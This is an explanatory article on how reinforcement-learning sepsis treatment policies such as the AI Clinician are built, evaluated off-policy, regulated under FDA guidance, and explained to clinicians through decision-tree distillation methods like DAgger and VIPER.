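# Explaining reinforcement-learning treatment policies to clinicians

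## Learned treatment policies and the methods used to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions that maximize the total reward over time. Medical researchers use it to derive treatment policies from hospital records. A treatment policy is a rule that specifies a treatment for each condition a patient may be in, and it is applied again whenever the condition changes. The best-known examples concern sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction, and most of what researchers know about explaining such policies to clinicians comes from work on sepsis in intensive care.

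In an invented case, a 64-year-old man with pneumonia and sepsis has been in intensive care for six hours. His mean arterial pressure is 62 mmHg, a little under the usual target of 65, and he has already had two litres of fluid through a drip. His doctor can give him more fluid, and she can also start norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by constricting blood vessels). She leans towards another half litre of fluid. A program on her screen recommends less than 180 mL over the next four hours, together with a moderate dose of norepinephrine, and she asks why.

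Medicine has no settled answer that a clinician could check the program's recommendation against. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) list questions that remain open in intensive care: how much fluid an individual patient needs, when to start vasopressors, and how to balance the two. If a textbook gave the correct dose, the clinician could compare the recommendation with it and ignore how the program got there. Without one, she has to rely on her own judgement, her observation of the patient, and whatever explanation the program's designers supply.

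### States, actions, rewards and values

A state is the summary of the patient's measurements and history that the policy receives at one time step. An action is a treatment that a doctor can give during that step. A reward is a number, chosen by the designers, that scores what happens next. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. The choice of reward strongly affects what the policy learns. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a policy rewarded for short hospital stays may learn to discharge patients too early, and that death, the outcome that matters most, occurs at most once per patient and so gives the algorithm little to learn from.

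The Q-value ties these together. It is the expected long-run reward of taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) · ( R(s′) + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ), summed over all possible next states s′

Here T(s′, s, a) is the probability that treatment a in state s leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The value of a treatment is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of following the policy from then on, averaged over the states that may come next.

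Suppose norepinephrine gives the man a 70% chance of reaching a state with a value of 60 and a 30% chance of reaching one with a value of 10, while more fluid gives him a 50% chance of each. With no reward on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, norepinephrine has a Q-value of about 44.6 and fluid has one of about 34.7. A policy that picks the highest Q-value recommends norepinephrine. The values 60 and 10 are themselves averages over everything that may happen afterward if the policy keeps choosing the treatment.

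In games and robotics, an algorithm usually learns these values by trying actions and observing the results. It may not experiment on patients this way, so healthcare relies mostly on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past treatment. The algorithm can only learn about treatments that doctors chose, in the situations where they chose them.

### How the AI Clinician was built

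Most research with clinicians is based on the AI Clinician, a model that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, describes it as the most prominent attempt to learn sepsis treatment from past patients. The team trained the model on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, setting aside a fifth of them for validation. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from eRI, a Philips database that covers many American hospitals.

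Komorowski and colleagues first divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each step holds 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors the patient had received. When a step contained several readings of one variable, they averaged them (heart rate, for instance) or added them up (urine output). Four hours is a long time in septic shock, and they concede that the interval is coarse, but they defend it as a compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change.

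To define the states, the team used a clustering algorithm to sort the time steps into 750 groups, so that patients in the same group had similar recorded variables, and then added two end states for death and discharge. More than 1,000 groups would have left many of them nearly empty. A drawback of clustering is that the model treats everyone in a group alike and assumes that the group contains all the relevant information about a patient, however the patient got there.

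The actions are simpler. For each four-hour step, the team took the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. They divided each into five levels, one for none and four ranges with equal numbers of nonzero values, which gives 25 combinations. The man's recommendation above is one of them, with fluid between 50 and 180 mL and vasopressor between 0.08 and 0.22 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

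The team estimated the transition probabilities T by counting how often each treatment combination in a given state led to each next state. If doctors had chosen a combination 50 times in one state, and 20 of those patients moved next to state 97, the probability of that transition would be 0.4. The team dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which only partly kept the model from recommending treatments that hardly anyone had tried. By the team's own later count, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, the model recommended an action that doctors had seldom taken.

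At the end of each patient's record, the model received a reward of plus 100 if the patient survived 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 18 steps (the full 72 hours) away keeps about 83% of its weight, so outcomes well beyond the next blood pressure reading influence the model's choices. Komorowski and colleagues chose to reward survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short run have sometimes worsened survival in trials.

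Policy iteration produced the policy. It starts with a random action for each state and calculates the value of every state under those actions. It then switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, recalculates the values, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the eRI data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have been on them 30% of the time if their doctors had followed the policy.

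The AI Clinician's recommendation can be explained completely, but the explanation is of no use to the doctor. The model recommends a combination of treatments because the patient is closest to the centre of, say, group 412, and that combination has the highest Q-value of those the model allows for the group. Anyone can print the policy, which is a table with 750 rows, but the rows have no clinical names, and each Q-value sums up thousands of possible futures in one number.

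To examine what the model relied on, Komorowski and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict when a patient would receive a drug, once from the doctors' decisions and once from the model's. They then ranked the variables by how much each helped the prediction, and concluded that the model relied mainly on sensible clinical parameters. Responding to critics a few months later, they defended the ranking as a way to compare the two policies but agreed that it does not explain the model's decisions for individual patients, which are the decisions doctors ask about.

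Other groups used continuous patient states instead of clusters. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had already done this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Such a model can distinguish two patients whom a cluster would group together, but its policy can't be printed as a table.

### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

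A doctor might want to know whether the policy works before asking for explanations. Testing a bad policy on patients would put them at unacceptable risk, so Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data produced by other decision-makers. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives a large weight to past patients whose doctors treated them as the policy would have and very little weight to the rest. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes is the policy's estimated value.

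The weight builds up step by step. At each four-hour step one takes the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient in fact received, and divides it by the probability that doctors would choose it in that state. Multiplying these ratios over the whole record gives the patient's weight w. With G for the discounted reward that each patient's record ended in, the estimate over all patients i is

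V = Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a policy always picks the same action in a state, one disagreement with the doctor's choice sets the ratio to zero and excludes the patient's whole record from the estimate. The team therefore softened the policy for the evaluation, letting it take its recommended action 99% of the time and spreading the remaining 1% over the other actions. Disagreement still greatly reduces a patient's weight. In a hypothetical state, doctors might choose the recommended action 30% of the time and a particular other action 20% of the time. A patient who received the recommended action would have his weight multiplied by 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, while a patient who received the other action would have his multiplied by about 0.002. The second patient would then count for roughly one sixteen-hundredth as much as the first, after only one of as many as eighteen steps.

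On the eRI data, the method gave the AI Clinician a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' own policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. The gap is large, but there are reasons not to read it as lives saved. In Zhao's summary, importance sampling is unbiased when the records cover the policy's choices well, but its variance can be extreme because a few heavily weighted patients may determine the result. The weighted form reduces the variance but adds some bias. When the team re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 clusterings, the cautious lower bound for the AI Clinician stayed above the upper bound for the doctors 66.4% of the time, and the two ranges overlapped in the rest.

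In a 2019 dispute, Russell Jeter and colleagues observed that a policy of never giving any drug also scored better than the doctors in most runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the weighting discards patients who received a drug, so the no-drug policy gets its score from the healthiest people in the database. They added that their own policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so its score cannot come from the same effect. The weighting explains the odd result, but it also means that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above hospital practice when patients whose treatment matches the policy are less ill. A policy that treats more than doctors do avoids the crudest version of this error, but it may still be subject to a milder one, in which doctors happen to agree with it mostly in patients who were going to recover.

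The same reply describes a check on the transition probabilities. The team used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of them died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under ordinary care. It cannot show that the probabilities hold under a different treatment policy, especially where doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records.

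### How close these policies are to the bedside

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their model was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and would need prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients during their treatment. The field has not come much further since. Zhao sorts the evidence for healthcare reinforcement learning into six ascending levels: formulating the problem, checking whether the data can answer it, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. Studies in acute care commonly train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and then compare estimated returns or count how often doctors agreed with the policy, which is work at the third level. Most policies have not reached the stages between that level and a controlled trial, such as silent deployment, in which the program runs on live patients but staff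 do not see its output.

Other parts of medicine are somewhat ahead. Mobile health programs, which decide when to send a patient a message or reminder, more often include randomised experiments, though these tend to measure short-term behaviour rather than health. Banumathi, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine*, cite proof-of-concept trials of blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes and hormone therapy for prostate cancer as signs of real clinical use. Such trials are some way from routine care, and neither disease requires a doctor to decide within minutes rather than weeks, as sepsis does.

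In a prospective study, researchers also have to test the doctor and the program together. Doctors accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so the treatment a patient receives depends on both. Anything the screen shows beside the dose, including an explanation, is part of the intervention. Zhao warns that an explanation produced after the fact may sound plausible without being faithful to what drove the output.

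### What US guidance asks about the basis of a recommendation

Doctors' ability to review a recommendation has a definite role in American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal category of medical devices, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but like other guidance of its kind, it sets out the agency's thinking and is not binding.

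Software is exempt from classification as a device only if it meets four criteria. Roughly, the first three are that it must not process medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. The fourth is that it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them in treating an individual patient.

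The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, the intended users and patients, and the inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and what results it had in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should present the relevant information and flag anything missing or unexpected. The agency adds that seeing how the logic applied to the patient helps a professional understand the recommendation. One of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because the professional learns nothing about the key variables behind the suggestion. The FDA does not require a readable model. A neural network could qualify if the accompanying material were good enough, although a policy tested only by off-policy evaluation would have little to report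 from clinical studies.

For sepsis, however, even a good explanation would probably not earn the exemption. The FDA does not regard software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. They do not include a program for vasopressor dosing, but such a program recommends a specific treatment for an often urgent decision, so it would probably be regulated as a device too.

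The 2026 revision loosened some of this. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded time-critical software under the third criterion and made urgency a factor under the fourth. It also relaxed the transparency requirement, so a summary of the general approach now suffices if the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation from it. The agency notes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether doctors do understand it.

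### Explanation methods from supervised learning

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, many of which explain policies by adapting tools first used on classifiers. A classifier is trained by supervised learning. It learns from examples with known answers, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and then assigns a label to a new case.

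Model compression began as a way to save memory and computing time. Engineers ran a large model on many inputs, collected its outputs, and trained a small model to reproduce them. This kind of training is called distillation. If the small model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, people can also read it. The tree is then a surrogate, a simpler model shown in place of the original. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. Fidelity is easy to interpret for a classifier, since 95% fidelity means that the tree misrepresents the model in one case out of twenty. For a policy, however, small disagreements may add up over many steps.

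A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a model to give a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017, with automated decisions such as refused loans in mind. A bank might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that its model would have approved her at £36,000. To find such a case, the method searches for an altered input x′ that makes λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) as small as possible, where f is the model, y′ is the wanted output, d is the distance from the real input x, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the wanted output. The result is the nearest case with a different decision, and the applicant can understand it without knowing how the model works.

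Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. Saliency methods use gradients or perturbations to estimate how much the output would change if a single input changed slightly. For an image classifier, the scores form a map of the pixels to which the label is most sensitive. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 10% without any of his data, 16% given only his lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), 14% given only his blood pressure, and 26% given both. Lactate adds 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 9. Blood pressure adds 4 or 10, so its share is 7, and the two shares sum to the 16-point rise in the estimate.

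These methods differ considerably in technique, but they were developed for the same kind of problem and assume its conditions. Cases are independent, so the model's output for one X-ray has no effect on the next. Each case has one output to explain, a label or a risk, which is complete once the model has produced it. The inputs, such as an applicant's income or a patient's lactate, exist before any model is applied and would be the same if a different model were used. Under these conditions, it makes sense to take a single case, vary its inputs, and observe how the output changes.

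### What a sequence of decisions changes

None of the three conditions holds for a treatment policy. The policy will choose a treatment for the man with pneumonia again in four hours, and then again, and the treatment he receives now affects his state at the next decision. His successive states are stages of one course of illness, so an error at noon changes his condition at four o'clock.

Some of the inputs are also consequences of treatment. A patient's blood pressure at four o'clock depends on the norepinephrine he got at noon. The AI Clinician's 48 state variables include the fluids and vasopressors a patient has already received. Once a hospital follows a policy, an explanation of the policy's recommendations would cite data that the policy partly produced.

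The output is also incomplete unless the later treatment policy is specified. Unlike a classifier's risk score, which describes the patient's current state, a Q-value is the value of taking an action and then continuing treatment under a stated policy. For the same patient in the same state, giving norepinephrine now may have a high value if that policy lowers the dose tomorrow morning, and a much lower value if it does not.

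As a result, "why" can mean several things. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they address a single action, a particular sequence of events, or the whole policy. The doctor may want to know why the program recommends norepinephrine over fluid now. She may want to know why it rates the man's prospects at 45 and not at 70, which is a question about a value. Or she may want to know why it favors early vasopressors and sparing fluids over the whole three days, when she would have done the opposite. A chart of the most influential inputs at this step addresses at most the first question.

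## Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A doctor who asks why, over three days, the program favors early vasopressors and limited fluids needs a description of the whole policy that is short enough to read. A decision tree distilled from the policy can provide this. Each test in the tree, such as whether mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, leads to another test or to a leaf, which names a treatment. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf.

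### Fitting a tree and measuring its fidelity

The researchers begin with a large set of patient states, usually the time steps in a hospital database. They run the policy on every state and record the action it recommends, regardless of what the doctor did. A standard algorithm such as CART (classification and regression trees) then fits a tree to these recommendations. It tries every variable and cutoff, keeps the split that best separates the recommended actions, and repeats the search on each side until the tree reaches a depth limit. The researchers then measure the tree's fidelity on states they had set aside.

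*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies this procedure to teams of software-controlled agents. It uses 100,000 labelled states for fitting and 20,000 for measuring fidelity.

A hypothetical tree might classify the man with pneumonia using two tests. His blood pressure is below 65 and he has already had more than 1.5 litres of fluid, so he reaches a leaf labelled "little fluid, moderate norepinephrine". The doctor can see from the other leaf under the fluid test that the policy would have given him more fluid if he had received less so far. This answers her question, as long as the tree represents the policy accurately.

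A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial tree would do. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors only 30% of the time in the eRI data, so a single-leaf tree that always predicts "no vasopressor" would match it on that decision in 70% of steps without explaining anything.

### How disagreements add up

Suppose a tree has a fidelity of 95% at each four-hour step and its disagreements with the policy are independent of one another. Over three days, or 18 steps, the tree would match the policy at every step for about 40% of patients (0.95^18 ≈ 0.40). For the other 60%, it would recommend a different treatment from the policy at least once. To match the policy at every step for 95% of patients, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.7% per step.

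The independence assumption is probably false. A tree that disagrees with the policy about a patient at noon is likely to disagree again at four o'clock, since the patient's state will not have changed much. The average would still be 0.9 disagreements per patient, but they would fall on fewer patients, each with several.

That average holds only for patient states like those in the tree's training data, and treating patients according to the tree will lead to other states. Suppose the tree recommends another litre of fluid where the policy would have started norepinephrine. Four hours later, the patient is overloaded with fluid and his blood pressure is still low. Patients treated by the policy seldom reach such a state, so the training data contain few examples of it, and the tree's next recommendation is close to a guess.

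Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. A learner that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits may make as many as T²ε errors over T steps when it acts for itself, because one early error can spoil every later step. With 18 steps and an error rate of 5%, a tree that always found its way back to familiar states would make 0.9 errors per patient. If every choice after the first error were wrong as well, it would make about 6.5. (The formula T²ε gives 16.2, which is a looser ceiling.)

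The policy still produces the recommendations, and the doctor only reads the surrogate tree. But if she uses the tree to predict what the policy will advise tonight and then tomorrow morning, its errors at one step carry over to the next.

### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to fit the learner to the states that its own mistakes lead to. They call the algorithm DAgger, for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

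1. The original policy controls the system for a while, and the researchers fit a first tree to the states it visits.
2. The tree takes control and makes mistakes, which lead it into unfamiliar states.
3. The original policy labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The researchers add the labelled states to the earlier ones, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and return to the second step.

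Training stops after a set number of rounds, and the tree that does best on validation data becomes the final policy. The performance lost through imitation then grows in proportion to the number of decisions in an episode, T, rather than to T², provided that the original policy could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. This assumption is reasonable for the racing game on which Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, but it may not hold for septic shock.

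DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that it produces much larger trees than necessary as a result, and they proposed an algorithm called VIPER that uses the policy's Q-values as well as its actions. VIPER keeps DAgger's loop but gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

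V(s) is the value of the state if the policy chooses the action, so the weight is the largest loss in value that one wrong action could cause. In the previous section's example, the man with pneumonia had Q-values of 44.6 for norepinephrine and 34.7 for fluid. If those were his only options, his state would have a weight of 9.9. A recovering patient whose options have values of 80 and 79.5 has a weight of 0.5. Before fitting each tree, VIPER samples the collected states in proportion to their weights, so the man's state would turn up about twenty times as often as the recovering patient's.

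Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because they are easier to verify mathematically, and the weighting produced smaller ones. On a version of the video game Pong in which the program receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The number of nodes needed varies widely by task. Three were enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, but for a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes still scored slightly below the neural network it imitated.

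### When fidelity and value disagree

The weighting changes what the tree is for. Suppose a tree is limited to one leaf, and 95% of steps are routine ones in which the policy recommends no change in treatment. A wrong action in a routine step lowers the patient's chance of survival by 0.01. The other 5% are crises in which the policy recommends a vasopressor, and a wrong action lowers that chance by 0.40.

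| The single leaf | Fidelity | Average loss in survival probability per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No change" | 95% | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 |
| "Vasopressor" | 5% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 |

The second tree loses less than half as much value as the first. VIPER would choose it because crises make up 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.0095), or about 68%, of the weighted sample, and a tree with one leaf takes the majority action. But the second tree describes the policy less accurately than the first. A doctor who read it would conclude that the program gives vasopressors to everybody, which is false in 19 steps out of 20.

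The losses in the table assume that the policy resumes control after each wrong action and that crises stay at 5% of steps, though that share might change if every patient received vasopressors. Adding one test that distinguishes crises from other states would remove the conflict. Larger trees have the same conflict in a milder form at every leaf that groups states in which the policy acts differently.

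Bastani and colleagues prove a similar point with an artificial problem in which one simple policy agrees with the expert at every state but one and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Experiments show the same mismatch between agreement and reward. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) fitted trees to a Pong policy with ordinary VIPER and with an offline version that used only the states visited by the original policy. The two had equivalent fidelity, but ordinary VIPER scored 21.0 and the offline version −7.6 on a scale from −21 to 21.

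Li and colleagues also object to how VIPER uses Q-values. VIPER checks only whether the tree picked the right action, weighted by how bad the worst action would have been, so a vasopressor dose one level too low counts as much as no vasopressor at all. Their own criterion penalizes the tree based on the action it picks, using the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage is zero for the policy's own choice when that choice has the highest Q-value, and negative for anything worse. The tree should minimize the sum of −A(s, tree(s)) over all states.

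This criterion alone often did badly in small trees, so Li and colleagues added a fixed penalty for each disagreement with the policy, which restores some fidelity. With seven nodes on the cart-and-pole task, where the maximum score is 200, the criterion alone scored 112.5, plain imitation 167.8, and the combination 194.0. Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, a version of their method had the best average score in 15 of 18 settings.

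DAgger and VIPER also train the tree on states that it reached by mistake, including some that the original policy might never reach. Their influence on the tree's structure matters more for explanation than for control, because a doctor reading the tree may be studying branches for situations that the policy avoids.

The right measure depends on how the tree will be used. If it will replace the policy, its own performance matters most. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), on managing demand for language models, fits such trees by minimizing the loss in value at each state, weighted by how often the state occurs. The table above applies the same calculation to two groups of states. If the tree will only explain the policy, fidelity is the better measure, and developers should report it separately for states where a wrong action would be costly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via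 Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) at least measures performance and fidelity separately, by testing how long its tree balances a simulated system and how closely the tree's actions track the original controller's.

### Fitting trees without a simulator

DAgger and VIPER both require running unfinished trees in a setting where mistakes do no harm. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each, and trees at various stages of completion played nearly all of them. In a hospital, the equivalent would be treating several hundred patients according to early drafts of the tree. Li and colleagues' criterion doesn't require running the tree, but they collected their data by running the original policy, which a hospital also can't do before a trial.

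Developers of clinical trees generally have to use patient states from hospital records, which result from clinicians' own treatment. Fidelity in those states shows how well the tree describes the policy's advice for patients treated in the usual way. A doctor needs this information when the program gives its first recommendation for a patient, but it becomes less relevant with each recommendation she accepts. Because the AI Clinician uses vasopressors more than doctors do, patients treated on its advice would soon differ from those in the records, and nobody has measured how well a tree would describe the policy for them.

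A simulator built from the records, such as the AI Clinician's transition probabilities, is a partial substitute. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a sepsis model of this general type to construct only the states that a trained policy would reach, then checks the policy's properties on them. A developer could likewise construct the states that a tree would reach and measure its fidelity on them. But such a model is least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom gave, which are the ones for which a simulator would be most useful.

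In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues used simulations of the biology of sepsis to look for policies that are readable without a surrogate. The simulated treatment acts on cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. A policy can make unlimited mistakes in these simulations without harming patients, but the simulations don't include the doctor's choice between fluid and norepinephrine.

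VIPER's weights can be calculated without new roll-outs, since an offline policy has Q-values for every recorded state, but they may be unreliable in a severe crisis. The formula uses the lowest Q-value in each state, which in a crisis will often belong to something doctors hardly ever do, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient in deep shock. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* notes that reinforcement-learning models tend to overrate treatments with little testing behind them. If the model overrates the worst option, the weight comes out too small, and the tree's training puts too little emphasis on a state it should get right.

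### Trees fitted to clinical policies

The highest reported fidelity for a clinical tree comes from sepsis. Lan, Yu and Charles (2025), in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values, on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. Their baseline network agreed with clinicians at a rate of 0.231. They then added a term to the training that pulls the network towards clinicians' recorded choices, and agreement rose to 0.906, with no loss in the policy's value by their account. They distilled the networks into what they describe as shallow trees, with a fidelity of at least 0.998. (A second workshop paper by the same team, *Black Box to Bedside*, gives the same figures and is not an independent replication.)

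At a fidelity of 0.998, a patient has about a 96% chance of passing through 18 steps without a disagreement, if the disagreements are independent, compared with 40% in the earlier example. A tree with eight leaves can recommend at most eight treatments, so eight or fewer treatments must account for at least 99.8% of the policy's recommendations. Because such a shallow tree fits so well, the policy must be fairly simple in the states where the researchers tested it.

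Keeping the policy close to clinicians' choices probably contributed to this, and it also makes the records a much better guide to the states that the policy would produce. A policy that agrees with doctors 23% of the time would match them for three steps in a row in only about 1% of patients, so patients treated under it would almost immediately reach states outside the records. At 90.6% agreement, it would match them for three steps in 74% of patients.

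On the other hand, there is less to explain when a policy mostly repeats what doctors do. Doctors will ask about the 9.4% of cases where the policy disagrees with them. Even if all the tree's errors fell among those cases, it would still match the policy in about 98% of them, though in general a tree can do well overall and fail on the disagreements. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the policy is right to disagree with the doctors.

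Lan and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the trees: greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. In Q-regression, a tree predicts the Q-value of each action, and the recommendation is the action with the highest prediction. Li and colleagues tested this approach on the cart-and-pole task, where it never scored above 26.4 out of 200 with trees of up to 63 nodes, while plain imitation reached 190. A likely reason is that Q-values differ much more between states than between actions in the same state. In sepsis, a tree of limited size would use most of its tests to distinguish how ill patients are, leaving few to determine which treatment is better.

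Claims that a tree preserves a policy's value need caution in any clinical setting. Off-policy evaluation relies mainly on patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. A tree that simplifies the policy will match a somewhat different group of patients, so a small difference between the two estimates may have little to do with the treatments. The result also depends on the reward. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) trained models to choose ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients in Dutch intensive care units. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well at first, but 44% of those were suboptimal when the team changed the balance between short-term rewards, such as better oxygenation, and final ones, such as survival. The study examined its policies with charts and did not distill them into trees, but a tree that matches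 a policy's value under one reward could also fall short under another.

Drug dosing is a cleaner case because pharmacologists can simulate many drugs well. *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing* (Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas, 2024) deals with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies more than twentyfold between patients. Doctors monitor it with the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and many adjust the dose with a printed table that gives a percentage change for each INR range. The team trained a policy on virtual patients, simulated with a model of how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and how the drug affects clotting. Each state consisted of the last two INR values, the last dose, and the number of days on that dose. The team left out genetic information because their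 earlier work had shown that it added little.

Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues made their policy easier to distill by training it with a set of techniques they call action forging, which push it towards fewer dose changes and fewer different sizes of change. They then fitted a decision tree and rewrote it as a dosing table of the kind doctors already use. They report that the table is as easy to understand as current protocols and outperforms the standard dosing algorithms they compared it with. The table can replace the network altogether, so a doctor who uses it can read the rule that sets the dose, and how closely the table matches the network hardly matters. However, the evidence for its performance so far comes only from virtual patients, so its reliability depends on how realistic they are.

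A surrogate can predict benefits accurately and still misdescribe decisions, as an example from diabetes shows. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) uses the PIMA diabetes data to decide who should have priority for a hypothetical reduction in body mass index when only 70% of people can receive it. Each person gets a single decision, so errors cannot accumulate over later steps. A random forest estimates each person's benefit, and a shallow surrogate explains the forest by predicting those estimates. One of the surrogate's groups contains 80 people with a moderate score for family history and an average estimated benefit of about 25 percentage points. The surrogate describes the whole group as likely to benefit, but the forest gives priority to only some of its members, so a doctor who read only that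 description could not tell which patients the forest would choose. The paper states that the surrogate is for interpretation and does not make the allocation.

### Merged actions and unstable splits

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it leaves out at least 17 combinations, and including all 25 requires a depth of at least 5. Developers can avoid this by merging actions, for example into four groups based on whether the policy gives fluid and whether it gives a vasopressor. Merging raises fidelity without making the tree better at describing doses. The man's recommended dose range becomes "some vasopressor", and the leaf would be the same if the policy gave him several times as much. Fidelity for merged actions can't be compared with fidelity for the original 25.

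Two separate trees, one for fluid and one for vasopressor, would need only five labels each. But if each has a fidelity of 95%, both match the policy in only 90% to 95% of states. Separate trees also hide the trade-off between the two treatments, which the doctor asked about. Merging the actions before distillation, as in the warfarin study, represents the policy more accurately than merging them afterwards, because the policy then chooses from the simpler set of doses itself.

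A tree can also change a great deal when developers refit it on slightly different data. CART keeps the best split at each point even if the runner-up is nearly as good. Low blood pressure and high lactate often occur together in septic shock, so suppose a first test on lactate sorts 8,412 of 10,000 states correctly and one on blood pressure sorts 8,405. A few different patients in the sample could make blood pressure the first test, and since every later test depends on the first, the rest of the tree could change too. Doctors might then get different explanations of what matters from two trees that choose the same treatment in nearly every state.

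Li and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of split is arbitrary. Suppose the policy recommends no change in 950 of 1,000 states and a vasopressor in the other 50. A test on lactate could isolate 100 states that include 45 of the 50. "No change" is still the majority on both sides, so the tree still makes 50 errors, and an algorithm that only counts errors would rate the lactate test no higher than a test on an irrelevant variable such as the day of the week. Li and colleagues instead use a measure based on entropy, which favors splits that separate the actions even when the number of errors stays the same. The usual versions of CART have a comparable safeguard. Neither helps when two good splits are nearly tied, but developers can gauge the problem by refitting the tree on many random samples of patients and reporting how often the same tests appear near the top.

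### Splits are not causes

CART chooses a test such as "lactate above 4" because it helps to predict the policy's recommendations. It might do so even if the policy ignored lactate and relied on blood pressure, with which lactate is correlated, so a doctor can't tell from the tree whether the policy recommends norepinephrine because of the lactate. Nor does the tree show that lowering the lactate would change what the patient needs, since it only describes a policy learned from records in which sicker patients received more treatment.

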